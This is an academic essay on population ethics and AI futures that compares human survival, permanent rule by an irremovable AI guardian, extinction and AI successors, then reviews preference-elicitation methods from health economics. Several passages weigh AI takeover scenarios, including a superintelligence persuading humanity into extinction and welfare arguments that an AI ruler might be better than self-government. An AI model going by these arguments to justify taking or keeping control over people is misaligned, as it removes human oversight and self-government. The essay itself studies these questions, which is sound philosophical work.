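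### "Worse for someone" and "worse"

In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (2017) returns to this problem. He imagines that people discover how to live for a thousand years, but in a way that leaves them unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life. Human history ends when the last of them dies, yet it is hard to name anyone whom this has harmed.

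Under what Parfit calls the *Narrow Telic Principle*, one outcome can be worse than another only if it would be worse for someone. The people who chose long lives get what they wanted, and the people who might have come later never exist. The principle therefore implies that the end of history is no worse than a future with billions of happy descendants. Parfit thought this deeply mistaken, given what humanity's successors could achieve over the next million or billion years, but he accepted that the mistake isn't obvious.

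"Worse for someone" compares how two outcomes go for a particular person, while "worse" compares the outcomes as wholes. Theories are called *person-affecting* if they make whether an outcome is worse depend on whether it is worse for someone. Pummer writes in *The Worseness of Nonexistence* that many people are strongly attracted to the thought that one outcome can be better or worse for a person than another only if she exists in both. Anyone who accepts both this thought and a person-affecting theory has to leave people who would never be born out of the case against extinction.

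The usual argument for the second idea starts by supposing that existing is better for Mia than never existing. Never existing would then have been worse for her, but if she had never existed, there would have been no Mia for whom it could be worse. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2010) trace this worry to earlier work by Parfit and John Broome. They reply that Mia, who does exist, can judge her life better for her than never having lived, and that this doesn't imply she would have been badly off otherwise. Greaves and Cusbert (2021), in *Comparing existence and non-existence*, object that a common version of the argument would also imply that no world is better than any other for anyone.

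Parfit instead thought that causing someone to exist can be good for her even if never existing would not have been worse for her. He argued from the case of harm. If someone causes Sam to exist and Sam suffers for fifty years, that is bad for Sam, even though Sam would otherwise never have existed. By the same reasoning, a happy life is good for the person who has it, which Parfit calls an *existential benefit*. His *Wide Principle* says that an outcome is in one way worse if it benefits people less than another outcome would have benefited people, even if they are different people. The thousand-year lives are good for those who live them, but humanity's survival would have done far more good for the people who came later.

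The Wide Principle also matters for subordination. A decision to hand control to AI would change who meets whom and when they have children. After a century or two, probably nobody living under AI rule would have existed under human rule. A woman born in 2250 with a decent life couldn't complain that the handover had made her worse off, so the narrow principle gives no grounds for objecting to it on her behalf. Parfit's example is a cheap energy policy that ruins the climate for later people who would not have existed without the policy. He thought such a policy clearly makes something worse. With the Wide Principle, we can ask whether the people who would have lived under human rule would have had better lives than hers.

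Parfit once rejected the Wide Principle because it seemed to imply the *Repugnant Conclusion*, that an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent. A future in which an AI packed the planet with barely contented people might then rank above a flourishing democracy. By 2017 he believed that the principle could avoid such conclusions, but he left the essay unfinished.

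### Whether adding people is neutral

Many people think that adding a person to the world, at any level of wellbeing within a wide range, makes it neither better nor worse. Broome's *Climate Change and Population Ethics* calls this the *intuition of neutrality* and quotes the philosopher Jan Narveson: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Ordinary policy relies on this intuition. Broome (2005) points out in *Should We Value Population?* that when economists estimate the value of road safety, they count the people it saves but ignore all their descendants. But extinction is an extreme fall in population, and many people who find neutrality attractive also think extinction would be very bad.

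Broome rejects neutrality as a claim about goodness. Suppose four people exist and a fifth could join them, with a life worth either 60 or 40 on some scale. If both levels are neutral, and "neutral" means "equally good", then the world with her at 60 and the world with her at 40 are each as good as the world without her, and so as good as each other. But the world with her at 60 is better than the world with her at 40, because it is better for her and no worse for anyone else.

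Ignoring the extra person doesn't work either. In *The Value of a Person* (Broome and Morton, 1994), Broome imagines parents who could have one child with a wellbeing of 5, two children with 6 and 1, or two with 4 each. Suppose we judge each pair of options only by the people who exist in both. Then 6 and 1 is better than the single child, because the first child gets 6 instead of 5. The single child is better than 4 and 4, because the first child gets 5 instead of 4. But 4 and 4 is better than 6 and 1, where both children count, because its total is higher and equally shared. These judgements form a cycle, as Carla's did.

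Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, sets out a weaker version of neutrality that avoids some of these problems. Under this *restricted neutrality*, adding people is neutral only if no other outcome would be better for those same people. The fifth person's life at 40 is then not neutral if she could have had 60. The restriction gives us a reason to treat future people well if we create them, but by itself it gives no reason to create them, so it doesn't explain why a peaceful extinction would be bad.

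### Three positions on the badness of extinction

In *Not all extinctions are equal*, Akova (2026) separates the value of extinction from the value of the process that leads to it. The process can be better or worse depending on how much people suffer, whether they consent, whether anyone designed it, whether the decision was legitimate, and whether anyone can reverse it. Philosophers disagree about whether anything beyond the process matters.

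Some hold that only the way extinction happens can make it bad. Narveson saw nothing bad in everyone freely deciding not to have children. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reached a similar view from contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it violates a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. She argued that nobody could reasonably reject a principle allowing extinction if it did no unwanted harm to living people. Someone who holds this position can still think that a violent extinction would be the worst possible catastrophe, since no other could kill so many people. Its victims might also suffer in a way that victims of other disasters don't, because they would know that nobody would rebuild.

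Others hold that extinction is also bad because of what the world loses. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick wrote that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war. The astronomer Carl Sagan calculated in 1983 that if humanity lasted another ten million years at a constant size, with 100-year lifetimes, 500 trillion more people would live. That is about 60,000 for each person alive now. People who take this position may instead regret the end of science, music and friendship, or of the only creatures known to act for moral reasons.

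A third group holds that a world without humans could be better than one with them. The philosopher David Benatar argues that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is not bad unless it deprives someone. Some environmentalists think the planet would be better off without humans. Nearly everyone in this group rejects killing, and the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement asks people only to stop having children.

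The three positions come apart when we compare different ways in which a superintelligence might end humanity:

| What the superintelligence does | Bad only through the process | Bad also for what is lost | Could be better than continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuades everyone, with good arguments, not to have children | Not bad | Very bad | Good |
| Kills everyone instantly, without warning or pain | Very bad, unless death doesn't harm the person who dies | Very bad | A wrongful killing that leads to a better state |
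| Kills everyone slowly with drones and engineered diseases | Terrible | Terrible, mainly because of the lost future | A terrible process that leads to a better state |

Almost everyone condemns the massacre in the last row, so people can work together to prevent it without settling their disagreement. The disagreement matters more when they decide how much to spend on reducing a small risk. Using Sagan's figures, someone who counts future lives could think the stakes tens of thousands of times higher than someone who counts only the victims.

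The first row assumes that people can freely accept arguments from a system that might be able to talk them into anything. Akova suggests that preventing an extinction people have chosen would be paternalistic, but this applies only if the choice is really theirs. If the superintelligence could have argued equally well for the opposite conclusion, their agreement is weak evidence of what they want.

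### How three theories of welfare order the classes

A theory of welfare can't rank the three classes until someone specifies what each contains. Suppose that under survival, humanity governs itself and most people live well, but a few are miserable. Under subordination, a kind AI guardian rules the same number of people, and all of them live well. Under extinction, humanity ends through either a massacre or everyone's free decision not to have children, and no AI successors follow.

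| Theory | What it counts | Order, from best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | The sum of everyone's wellbeing, whenever they live | Subordination, survival, extinction of either kind |
| Narrow person-affecting view | Only what is better or worse for particular people | For people alive now: subordination, survival, massacre. Childlessness is no worse than survival if they don't mind it |
| Suffering-focused view | Mainly how much suffering there is | Childlessness, subordination, survival. The massacre's place depends on how much later suffering it prevents |

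The total view gives the simplest case against extinction. But according to *A simple argument for the badness of human extinction*, an online essay, this case runs into notorious difficulties and many philosophers reject it. The view's ranking also depends on leaving out humanity's successors. If AI systems replaced humanity in greater numbers and had better lives, the total view would rank extinction first.

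Person-affecting views can come close to suffering-focused ones. Pummer's *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem* describes a button that would create Eve, who would have sixty years of happiness and no suffering. If nobody presses it, Eve never exists and so has no complaint, but a person created to suffer does have one. On a theory that counts only such complaints, ten billion happy future lives add nothing, while one miserable life counts against the future. Childlessness would then be better than almost any future with people in it. Parfit rejected this asymmetry, arguing that if a wretched life can be bad for the person who has it, a happy life can be good in the same way.

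The suffering-focused order is less certain than it seems, because wild animals would go on suffering after humans were gone, and humans are the only species that might one day help them. If successors that could suffer replaced humanity, extinction could rank last.

All three theories put the guardian above human self-government in this example because none of them gives any weight to who rules.

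### What self-government is worth

Manuel Quezon, a leader of the Philippine independence movement, said that he would rather see his country run like hell by Filipinos than like heaven by Americans. He explained that Filipinos could always change a bad government of their own. This argument values control as a way to protect welfare, so anyone who objects to a guardian that is certain to stay kind needs a different reason.

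The political philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kindly master isn't free, even if the master never interferes, because the slave lives at the master's mercy. The subjects of an AI guardian are in the same position. People also value making their own history. A chess player who repeats moves from a computer may win every game, but the victories aren't hers. Similarly, a humanity that followed an AI's plan for a thousand years might have a splendid civilisation without having achieved much.

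People who would accept the guardian can point out that most of us have little say over humanity's future to lose. A farmer under a dictatorship has none now, and even a voter in a large democracy has almost none. Nobody steers humanity as a whole, since history results from billions of decisions that people make for their own reasons. The philosopher Richard Arneson argues that nobody has a basic right to a share of political power and that we should judge systems of government by their results. If he is right, a guardian that ended war and extreme poverty would have a strong claim to rule.

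The gains could also be very large. Suppose people live for 80 years when they govern themselves and would live for 160 under the guardian, and that self-government makes up a share *s* of the value of each year. Measured in years of self-governing life, the guardian offers

160 × (1 − *s*),

which is more than 80 unless *s* is at least one half. Few people think that half the value of an ordinary year comes from humanity's having the final say.

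However, the calculation treats self-government as something each person enjoys separately, when it may be more like a language. Each speaker of Welsh contributes very little to it, but if Welsh died out, the loss would go beyond the inconvenience to its speakers. And although nobody steers humanity now, people can still try to, as they do when they negotiate treaties, and permanent guardianship would end that possibility.

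Contentment under AI rule is also hard to interpret. An AI that educates every generation could probably raise people to be happy with almost any arrangement. Their contentment still counts for something, because parents and schools shape what people want in every society. It counts for more if they would still approve after learning how they came to hold their views and seeing how other societies live. People in Tegmark's Protector God scenario have never had that chance, because they don't know they have a ruler.

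It is reasonable to value self-government for its own sake, but harder to justify giving it absolute priority. Anyone who gave it absolute priority would have to reject the guardian even if half of all children died under human rule. If self-government has only limited value, enough extra welfare can outweigh it, and people's rankings will depend on how much better off humans would be under the guardian.

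The value of self-government is a reason to prefer survival to subordination, but it isn't obviously a reason to prefer extinction to subordination, because extinct humans don't govern themselves either. If subordination is bad only because people lack self-government, extinction involves the same lack and takes away everything else too. Someone who prefers extinction has to think that living under a ruler one can't remove is bad in itself, and bad enough to outweigh the good in people's lives. Individuals have sometimes chosen death over servitude, but making that choice for everyone, including children who might have been happy, is much harder to defend.

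### AI successors

If AI successors follow human extinction, survival must be compared with a world that contains them rather than with an empty one. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in *Mind Children* (1988), and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in a 1994 article, both suggested that it could be desirable for machines to replace humans.

Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) are more cautious in *Human Extinction and AI*. They think humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that we should try to prevent our extinction. But if a slow catastrophe, such as runaway climate change or a series of incurable viruses, made extinction unavoidable, they propose building humanoid robots to preserve some of that value. Some robots would imitate particular people, using their recorded memories and observed behaviour. An algorithm would select the traits that all the robots should share, probably including rationality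 and an aversion to harming others.

Lavazza and Vilaça doubt that such robots would be conscious in the way humans are, but think the robots would still have value. They could behave morally, preserve human knowledge, and perhaps restart life from chemical components or speed up the evolution of new conscious beings. Lavazza and Vilaça also suggest that a superintelligence that destroyed humanity might count as a "super-successor", because humans had created and educated it.

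Erler's reply, *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024), raises the worry that the resources would be better spent on preventing extinction. Erler also doubts that the plan would work if AI were the threat. Lavazza and Vilaça hope that a network of successors could resist a hostile superintelligence, but he points out that a network able to protect the successors should also be able to protect humans. He finds the super-successor unconvincing too, because in the standard stories the AI that destroys humanity is an unconscious tool pursuing a badly specified goal, for example by giving everyone cancer to find a cure faster.

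Erler's main objection concerns consciousness. He asks how many of us would want extra years of life as a kind of sleepwalker, writing brilliant books that no one, including us, would ever consciously read. If few of us would, it's unclear why a world of unconscious successors should have much value. This objection doesn't apply to conscious successors. Erler also considers a "benign" extinction, in which the species disappears but its members survive by becoming posthuman. He accepts that it may be wise to think about a fallback in case prevention fails.

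This exchange supports a narrower conclusion than Moravec's. If the successors were conscious and lived well, extinction would be better with them than without them. It doesn't follow that extinction with successors would be better than survival, and Lavazza and Vilaça don't claim that it would.

Some people welcome succession for its own sake. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable. He added that we can choose whether to see these successors as our offspring and take pride in them. The first claim is a forecast and doesn't support the second. We could also be proud of such successors, as parents are of their children, without dying out to make room for them.

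In Akova's scenario "Migration to Digital Heavens", everyone freely moves their mind into a digital world of endless happiness, and biological humanity ends. The value of this outcome depends on whether the digital people are the same individuals as those who migrated. If they are, the move is good for them and can be an improvement even on a narrow person-affecting view. If they are new people with the old memories, everyone who migrated has died, and the result could be an improvement only on a view that counts benefits to different people, such as Parfit's Wide Principle or the total view.

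The word "human" can hide these disagreements. In a 2021 paper, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use it for *Homo sapiens* and for any descendants of at least comparable moral status, including non-biological ones. Under that definition, machines could replace us without this counting as human extinction. Two people could therefore sign the same statement against human extinction even if one of them hoped our species would be replaced.

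The case for producing ever better lives can also be a case for replacing humans. Lavazza and Vilaça discuss Murphy's 2016 objection to the idea that we should continue the species because human life offers such great benefits. If benefits are what matter, and beings very unlike us could enjoy greater ones, the same reasoning supports replacing us with them.

### Incomparable or on a par

Suppose Dana is comparing two futures. In *Successors*, humanity has died out peacefully, and conscious AI systems govern themselves, explore the galaxy and live well. In *Guardianship*, humans live comfortably under an AI they can never remove. Dana has thought about both for a long time and can't say that either is better. She might conclude that they are equally good.

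The *small-improvement argument* shows why this is probably wrong. *Guardianship Plus* is the same as Guardianship except that everyone has one extra week of good health, so it is clearly better than Guardianship. If Guardianship and Successors were equally good, Guardianship Plus would also be better than Successors. But one extra week of health is very unlikely to convince Dana that it is. If her judgements are correct, Successors and Guardianship are not equally good and neither is better, so they are incomparable as defined earlier.

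The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks that many such pairs can be compared. She says that the two things are *on a par*, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. In her best-known argument, she compares Mozart with a series of sculptors. Mozart is clearly more creative than a very bad sculptor, so the two are comparable. If we improve the sculptor by tiny steps, no single step seems to make the two incomparable, so Mozart should still be comparable with a sculptor as good as Michelangelo. But neither artist is better, and the small-improvement argument shows that they aren't equal.

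Dana can make the same argument by starting with a miserable human zoo, which is clearly worse than Successors. She then improves the zoo a little at a time, with better food and more space, until it becomes Guardianship. If no small improvement can make the zoo incomparable with Successors, then Successors and Guardianship are on a par. A sceptic will notice that this resembles the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, though removing enough grains does.

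In either case, Dana can't place Guardianship at a single point on Ana's scale. A simple way to represent her view is to give each future a range of values:

| Future | Range of values |
|---|---|
| Successors | 0.40 to 0.90 |
| Guardianship | 0.50 to 0.80 |
| Guardianship Plus | 0.51 to 0.81 |

The small improvement raises both ends of Guardianship's range, but the new range still overlaps with that of Successors. Dana therefore has to be careful when she makes plans. She could reasonably switch from a plan for Guardianship Plus to one for Successors, and then just as reasonably to one for Guardianship, which is worse than the plan she started with.

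Incomparability also offers a way to defend the intuition of neutrality. If adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse, but not equally good either, Broome's argument about the fifth person no longer works. But Broome finds a new problem, which he calls *greedy neutrality*. World B is world A plus a woman whose life is in the neutral range. World C is the same as B, except that one man lives sixty years instead of eighty, and the woman's life is better by more than enough to make up for his loss. C is better than B, and B is not worse than A, so C is not worse than A. Yet C differs from A only in that the man loses twenty years and the woman exists, so adding her, which was supposed to be neutral, has cancelled out his loss.

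Suppose creating AI successors is neutral in this sense, and that taking resources from humans would benefit the successors by more than enough to compensate for the human losses. Then a world where humans have lost a great deal would not be worse than one where humanity flourished and never created successors. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that neutrality about new beings will protect humans from replacement.

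Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the intuition of neutrality*, replies that greediness is an acceptable feature of neutrality. On his account, two outcomes are incomparable if it is permissible to prefer either one to the other. This fits Dana's case well, since one reasonable person could care most about the continuation of humanity and prefer Guardianship, while another could care most about free and flourishing minds and prefer Successors.

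### Vagueness or ignorance

A simpler explanation is that one of Dana's futures is better and she doesn't know which. Suppose she can't tell which of two large jars of coins is worth more. Adding a penny to one jar won't help her decide, but each jar still contains an exact amount of money. She would react the same way to the extra week of health if she simply didn't know which future was better.

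People probably hesitate over real AI futures mostly out of ignorance. Nobody knows whether successors would be conscious or whether a guardian would stay kind, and learning more could settle many of these comparisons. But both answers are already part of the description of Dana's futures. If she still hesitates, it must be because she doesn't know something about value itself, such as how much self-government is worth compared with the survival of the species. That question may have an exact answer, but it's hard to see how anyone would find it.

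Another explanation is that "better" is vague, as "bald" is. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and likewise there may be no definite answer as to whether Successors is better than Guardianship. This explanation doesn't require a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. Broome has long favoured it and argues that vagueness leaves no room for incomparability, but Rabinowicz holds that the two can coexist.

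Each explanation suggests a different response. If Dana doesn't know enough to rank the futures, she should try to find out more and avoid irreversible choices in the meantime. If "better" is vague, she can draw a line somewhere, as legislators do when they set the age of adulthood at eighteen, though a slightly different line would be just as good. If the futures are on a par, Chang thinks a person can commit herself to one of them and so give herself a reason to choose it. That is a plausible way to choose a career, but it works less well for the fate of a species, because other people would have to live with Dana's commitment.

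Under any of these explanations, she can still rank other pairs. If her ranges are right, Successors and Guardianship are both better than a massacre that leaves an empty planet and worse than a free and flourishing humanity. She can also reject any plan that does worse than another for every combination of values within the ranges. Her ranking has a gap in the middle, but she can still use it to decide much of what to avoid.

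## How preferences among futures are elicited, and where the methods fail

Dana had thought about her two futures for a long time before anyone asked her to compare them. Most people haven't, so a researcher who wants to know their preferences has to choose a way of asking. *Elicitation* is any procedure for getting people to reveal or form preferences. Health economists have the most experience with it, because health services compare treatments partly by asking the public how bad various illnesses would be to live with. They have also had to account for people who consider some outcomes worse than death.

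### Rankings, ratings and differences

In a direct ranking, the researcher asks people to put survival, subordination and extinction in order of preference. The question is quick and hard to misunderstand, so it makes a good opening question. But the answers don't show how much more someone prefers one outcome to another, and Ana and Ben would give the same ranking. Comparing people's answers also requires assuming that they pictured roughly the same outcomes.

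On a rating scale, people mark each outcome on a line from 0 to 100, and the researcher treats the distances between the marks as differences in value. This assumes that ten points mean the same everywhere on the line, but people tend to spread their marks out whatever they are rating. An outcome's rating can also depend on the other items on the line. *Drop Dead* (Sampson, Parkin and Devlin, 2020) reviews health surveys in which researchers removed "dead" from the list of things to value. Values for illnesses rose in one study and fell in another. Including extinction on a list could therefore raise or lower the rating of subordination, and it's hard to predict which.

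Ratings also let people endorse every goal without choosing between them. Fathom's *AI Governance* describes an American survey that first asked people to rate twenty principles for a good future with AI, then restated the principles with their drawbacks, because people readily agree with abstract principles. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) found that Americans rated US dominance in AI as very important but preferred to have multinational bodies and public-private partnerships govern AI. The ratings alone wouldn't have shown how people weighed dominance against their other aims.

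Researchers can also ask people to compare the gaps between futures. Is the improvement from extinction to subordination larger than the improvement from subordination to survival? If Ana says yes, subordination is above 0.5 on her scale. The researcher can then describe a future that she places halfway between extinction and survival, then another halfway between that one and survival, and narrow the range with each answer. This method uses no probabilities, so people's dislike of risk doesn't affect the result. But it assumes that people can compare the sizes of two improvements, and many economists distrust such judgements because no ordinary choice reveals them.

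### The standard gamble

Health economists call the lottery that gave Ana a value of 0.95 the *standard gamble*. Dolan (1997), in *Issues in the Valuation of Health Outcomes*, describes its use in a British survey. Interviewers asked people to choose between ten years in some state of poor health and a treatment that would bring either ten years of full health or immediate death. The interviewer changed the treatment's chance of success in a "ping-pong" pattern, from 90 per cent to 10, then 80, and so on, until the person couldn't choose or changed her answer between two neighbouring figures. If she took the treatment at 70 per cent but refused it at 60, the state got a value of 0.65.

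The same procedure works for AI futures, with survival at 1 and extinction at 0. Elif can have subordination for certain, or a gamble that brings survival if it succeeds and extinction if it fails. She takes the gamble when the chance of survival is 80 per cent, refuses it at 60, and can't decide at 70. For her,

value of subordination = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

The researcher can use this number to predict which policies Elif would favour when each carries some risk. The prediction assumes that her preferences satisfy the lottery axioms and that she takes the stated probabilities at face value, which people often don't. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated in 1992 that a typical person choosing between possible gains gives a 70 per cent chance a weight of about 0.53 instead of 0.70. If Elif does the same, the gamble has overstated her true value for subordination, which is nearer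 0.53.

Elif's answer also combines her opinion of subordination with her attitude to risk. She might place subordination halfway between extinction and survival when comparing differences in value, yet demand a 70 per cent chance of survival because she hates gambling with the whole species. Someone choosing a policy for her may want to include that caution, but anyone who only wants to know how good she thinks life under AI rule would be should leave it out.

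People who refuse to gamble at all are harder to score. If the odds change in steps of ten percentage points, a person who accepts certain survival but rejects a 90 per cent chance of it gets 0.95, the midpoint. A person who would accept a 4 per cent risk of extinction gets the same score, although only the first might reject continuity altogether.

### When subordination is worse than extinction

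Farid would rather humanity died out than lived under AI rule. Elif's gamble can't measure this, because he would take it even with no chance of survival. The interviewer has to switch the outcomes, so that extinction becomes the certain option and the gamble offers a chance *p* of survival and otherwise subordination. If *s* is the value of subordination, Farid is indifferent when

0 = *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × *s*, so *s* = −*p* ÷ (1 − *p*).

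| Chance of survival at which he is indifferent | Value of subordination | Rescaled value (−*p*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.11 | −0.1 |
| 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 0.9 | −9 | −0.9 |
| 0.99 | −99 | −0.99 |

Values above extinction can't exceed 1, but values below it have no lower limit, and for anyone who would reject the gamble at every chance short of certainty, the value is minus infinity. The scale is lopsided because its unit is the distance from extinction to survival. If Farid answers 0.9, that distance is small compared with the distance from extinction down to subordination. If we instead put subordination at 0 and survival at 1, extinction is at 0.9 and no value looks extreme, though his preferences are the same.

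The choice of scale matters when researchers average people's answers. On a scale where extinction is 0 and survival is 1, nine people value subordination at 0.9 and Farid values it at −9. The average is −0.09, which ranks subordination below extinction even though nine of the ten people think it is nearly as good as survival. Averaging treats the gap between survival and extinction as equally important to everyone, but Farid's answer suggests that this gap matters much less to him than the gap between extinction and subordination.

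The lowest possible score can also depend on the questionnaire. Dolan's steps of ten percentage points made it −19. Many health surveys use a related method, the *time trade-off*, which replaces probabilities with years. For a state worse than death, people choose between dying now and living ten more years, split between that state and full health. Someone who needs nine years and nine months of full health to make up for three months in the state values it at −9.75 ÷ 0.25 = −39. Tilling, Devlin and colleagues (2008), in *Protocols for TTO Valuations of Health States Worse than Dead*, point out that the lowest score would have been −9 if the survey had used whole years and −119 if months.

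Health economists usually deal with this by compressing the negative values. Replacing −*p* ÷ (1 − *p*) with −*p*, as in the last column of the table, turns Farid's −9 into −0.9 and raises the group's average to 0.72. *Canadian Valuation of EQ-5D Health States* uses the equivalent formula for the time trade-off, which turns a raw score of −39 into −0.975. Other researchers count any value below −1 as −1. Sampson and colleagues call such choices strong but arbitrary.

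Compression stops one person's value from dominating the average, but the compressed values no longer match that person's choices. With subordination at −0.9, a coin toss between survival and subordination is worth 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.05 to Farid, slightly better than extinction. He has said that he would need a 90 per cent chance of survival, so a planner who relied on the compressed value would take a gamble that he rejects.

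Sampson and colleagues would prefer to stop using "dead" as an anchor. They trace the practice to a 1972 paper by George Torrance and co-authors, who set "dead" at zero for convenience, and they argue that utility theory doesn't require it. Their proposal suits health economics, where researchers mostly want to compare improvements in living patients' health. A survey about AI futures has to include extinction, because it is one of the futures we want to rank, but the survey needn't place it at zero.

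A single question can also cover both Elif and Farid. *A Spanish value set for the SF-6D based on the SF-12 v1* uses a comparison between two gambles. Applied to AI, one gamble gives a chance *p* of survival and otherwise extinction, and the other gives even chances of survival and subordination. At indifference,

*p* = 0.5 + 0.5*s*, so *s* = 2*p* − 1.

Elif would be indifferent at *p* = 0.85. Farid would prefer the first gamble even when *p* is 0, so the method shows that his value is below −1 but not how far below.

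*Assessing a dire fate* (2025), an experiment with 198 people, compared ways of valuing states worse than death. With the usual two-part time trade-off, more severe states didn't reliably get lower values. Single procedures corrected this, but the one based on time also led people to rate more states as worse than death. A researcher's choice of procedure could therefore decide whether some people's answers rank subordination above or below extinction.

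The word "extinction" is also ambiguous. Sampson and colleagues observe that "death" can mean the event of dying or the state of being dead, and people who call an illness worse than death may have either in mind. Farid might change his answer if he learned that extinction meant a massacre. His answer could also depend on whose life he imagines. According to *The Effect of Perspective, Duration, and Views on Death*, adults tend to give states of poor health lower values for themselves than for children, and the same state can be worse than death from one perspective and better from another.

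### A choice experiment about futures

In a *discrete choice experiment*, people choose between two detailed options, then repeat this with several more pairs. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used this method with 14,239 people in seven countries to compare proposals for regulating AI. To keep the comparison manageable, they varied only three features: the proposal's aim, whether governments or companies would do the regulating, and whether it would be national or international. Because these features varied independently, they could measure the effect of each one. For example, they found a gap of 12 percentage points between how often people chose proposals that favoured safety and those that favoured innovation.

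An experiment on long-run futures could use four features:

| Feature | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Who has final control until the year 3000 | Elected human governments | An AI system that nobody can remove |
| How well people live until then | About as well as today | Much better than today |
| How many people are alive at a time | 1 billion | 10 billion |
| What follows when humanity dies out peacefully in 3000 | Nothing | Conscious AI successors who live well |

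Humanity ends in every version because AI successors, as defined here, exist only after humans are gone. Without the fixed date, the fourth feature would depend on the third, and control and welfare would have no meaning in futures without people. The table gives 2⁴ = 16 futures, which form 120 pairs. Each person might see ten of these pairs.

Ben values subordination at 0.10, but we don't know why. He may object to having a ruler he can't remove, or he may be imagining a miserable life. The experiment can offer him a choice between AI rule with much better lives and human rule with lives like today's. If he chooses AI rule, misery was probably his main concern. A ranking of labels can't separate these reasons, because "subordination" differs from "survival" in who rules and in whatever else he associates with the word.

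The answers also show how much of one feature people would give up for another. In a common model, each feature adds a fixed amount to a future's value *V*, and

chance of choosing A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(*V*(B) − *V*(A))).

Suppose the estimates are 0.4 for human control and 1.2 for better lives, so human control counts for a third as much. AI rule with better lives then scores 0.8 higher than human rule with ordinary lives, and the model predicts that 69 per cent of people would choose it.

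These figures assume that the effects of the features add up. They may not, since people could care more about removing their rulers when they live badly, and the researcher would then have to estimate the combined effect of the two features. People may also add details of their own. Someone who reads that lives are good under an AI may assume that this won't last, and reject the future for a reason the table was supposed to exclude.

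The experiment doesn't yet include extinction in the near future. *A new method for valuing health* suggests a way to add it. It estimated each person's ranking of 243 health states, then found where "dead" belonged by comparing it with a state in the middle of the ranking and moving up or down according to the answer. Placing immediate extinction among 16 futures this way would take at most five questions. Estimating its place statistically, from everyone's combined choices, is riskier. *Rescaling quality of life values from discrete choice experiments* warns that if some people would never choose death over any living state, the resulting average includes infinite values.

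Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, show that averages can also mislead because the average effect of a feature can point the opposite way from the majority's preference. Suppose three of five people choose by welfare and prefer human control only as a tie-breaker, while the other two always choose AI control. If welfare varies at random between two levels, the three choose the human-controlled future 75 per cent of the time and the two never do, so human control is chosen 45 per cent of the time on average. AI control appears more popular, though three of the five prefer human control when all else is equal. *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes* defends the average as a meaningful summary of individual preferences, which it can be if it isn't reported as what most people want.

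### Deliberative panels

People answering a survey may have a minute to think about the next thousand years, while the randomly selected members of a deliberative panel get a few days, with briefing papers, experts to question and small-group discussions. The political scientist James Fishkin helped run such panels for electricity companies in Texas in the late 1990s. The share of customers willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52 to 84 per cent during the panels.

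The result is an estimate of what the public would think if everyone had the same information and time. It relies on the briefing being fair and on people having been persuaded by arguments rather than by confident speakers. Fairness was relatively easy to check in Texas because the companies knew roughly what wind power cost. A briefing on AI successors would have to cover whether they are conscious, and the experts disagree about that. Discussion can also push people towards extremes when they start out on the same side, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and his colleagues found with groups in Colorado. Random selection and trained moderators make this less likely. Panel members are no longer typical of the public once they have deliberated, so the method doesn't predict well how people would vote next month.

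### Answers that change with the question

If people had settled preferences, different ways of eliciting them should rank two options in the same order. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic tested this in 1971 with pairs of bets. In a typical pair, one bet offered a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. The other offered a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. The two were worth almost the same on average ($3.95 and $3.94). Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. Of 173 participants, 127 (73 per cent) showed this *preference reversal* every time they chose the safer bet.

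The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to show that the effect came from flaws in the experiments, such as weak incentives, but reported in 1979 that it persisted in their tests. One explanation is that people start from the amount they could win when pricing a bet, but pay more attention to the odds when choosing between bets. Something similar could happen with AI futures. A standard gamble draws attention to the risk of extinction, while a direct choice between two kinds of AI rule doesn't, so a person could favour a guardian in one task and a gatekeeper in the other.

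People can also be insensitive to *scope*, the size of what is at stake. In a study from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked different groups how much they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Critics replied that the questionnaire made the three losses seem similar by describing even the largest as only about 2 per cent of the population. They also noted that many other studies have found some sensitivity to scope. But the response is often weaker than it should be. Dolan mentions evidence that people's willingness to pay for safety responds too little to how much a measure reduces their risk of death.

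In the choice experiment, people might react little to the difference between 1 billion and 10 billion humans. Some could have a good reason, such as believing that extra people don't make a future better. Others may picture a crowd in both cases. The researcher would have to ask follow-up questions to tell the two groups apart.

People's answers can also depend on whether they see the options together. In 1996, the behavioural scientist Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay for two music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one offered $24 for the smaller and $20 for the larger. People who saw both offered $19 for the smaller and $27 for the larger. Most people can recognise a torn cover without a comparison, but they need to see another dictionary to know whether 10,000 entries is a lot.

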